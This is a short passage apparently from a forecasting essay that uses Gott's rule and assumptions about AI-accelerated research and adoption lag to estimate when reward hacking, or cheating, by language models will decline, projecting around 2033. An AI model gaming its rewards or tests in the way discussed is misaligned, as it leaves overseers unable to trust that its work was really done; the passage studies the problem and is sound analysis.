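The starting date matters because, under Gott's rule, a shorter past implies a shorter future. Starting in 2025 makes sense if we think serious work on cheating by language models began only then. But it leaves out nine years in which researchers knew about the general problem, and it makes any newly urgent problem look easy.

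A much larger speed-up would make adoption lag the most important assumption. If AI made research ten times as fast, the remaining fix lag in the starting estimate would shrink to about one year. Reward hacking would then decline around the end of 2033, and six of the seven years until then would be adoption lag.
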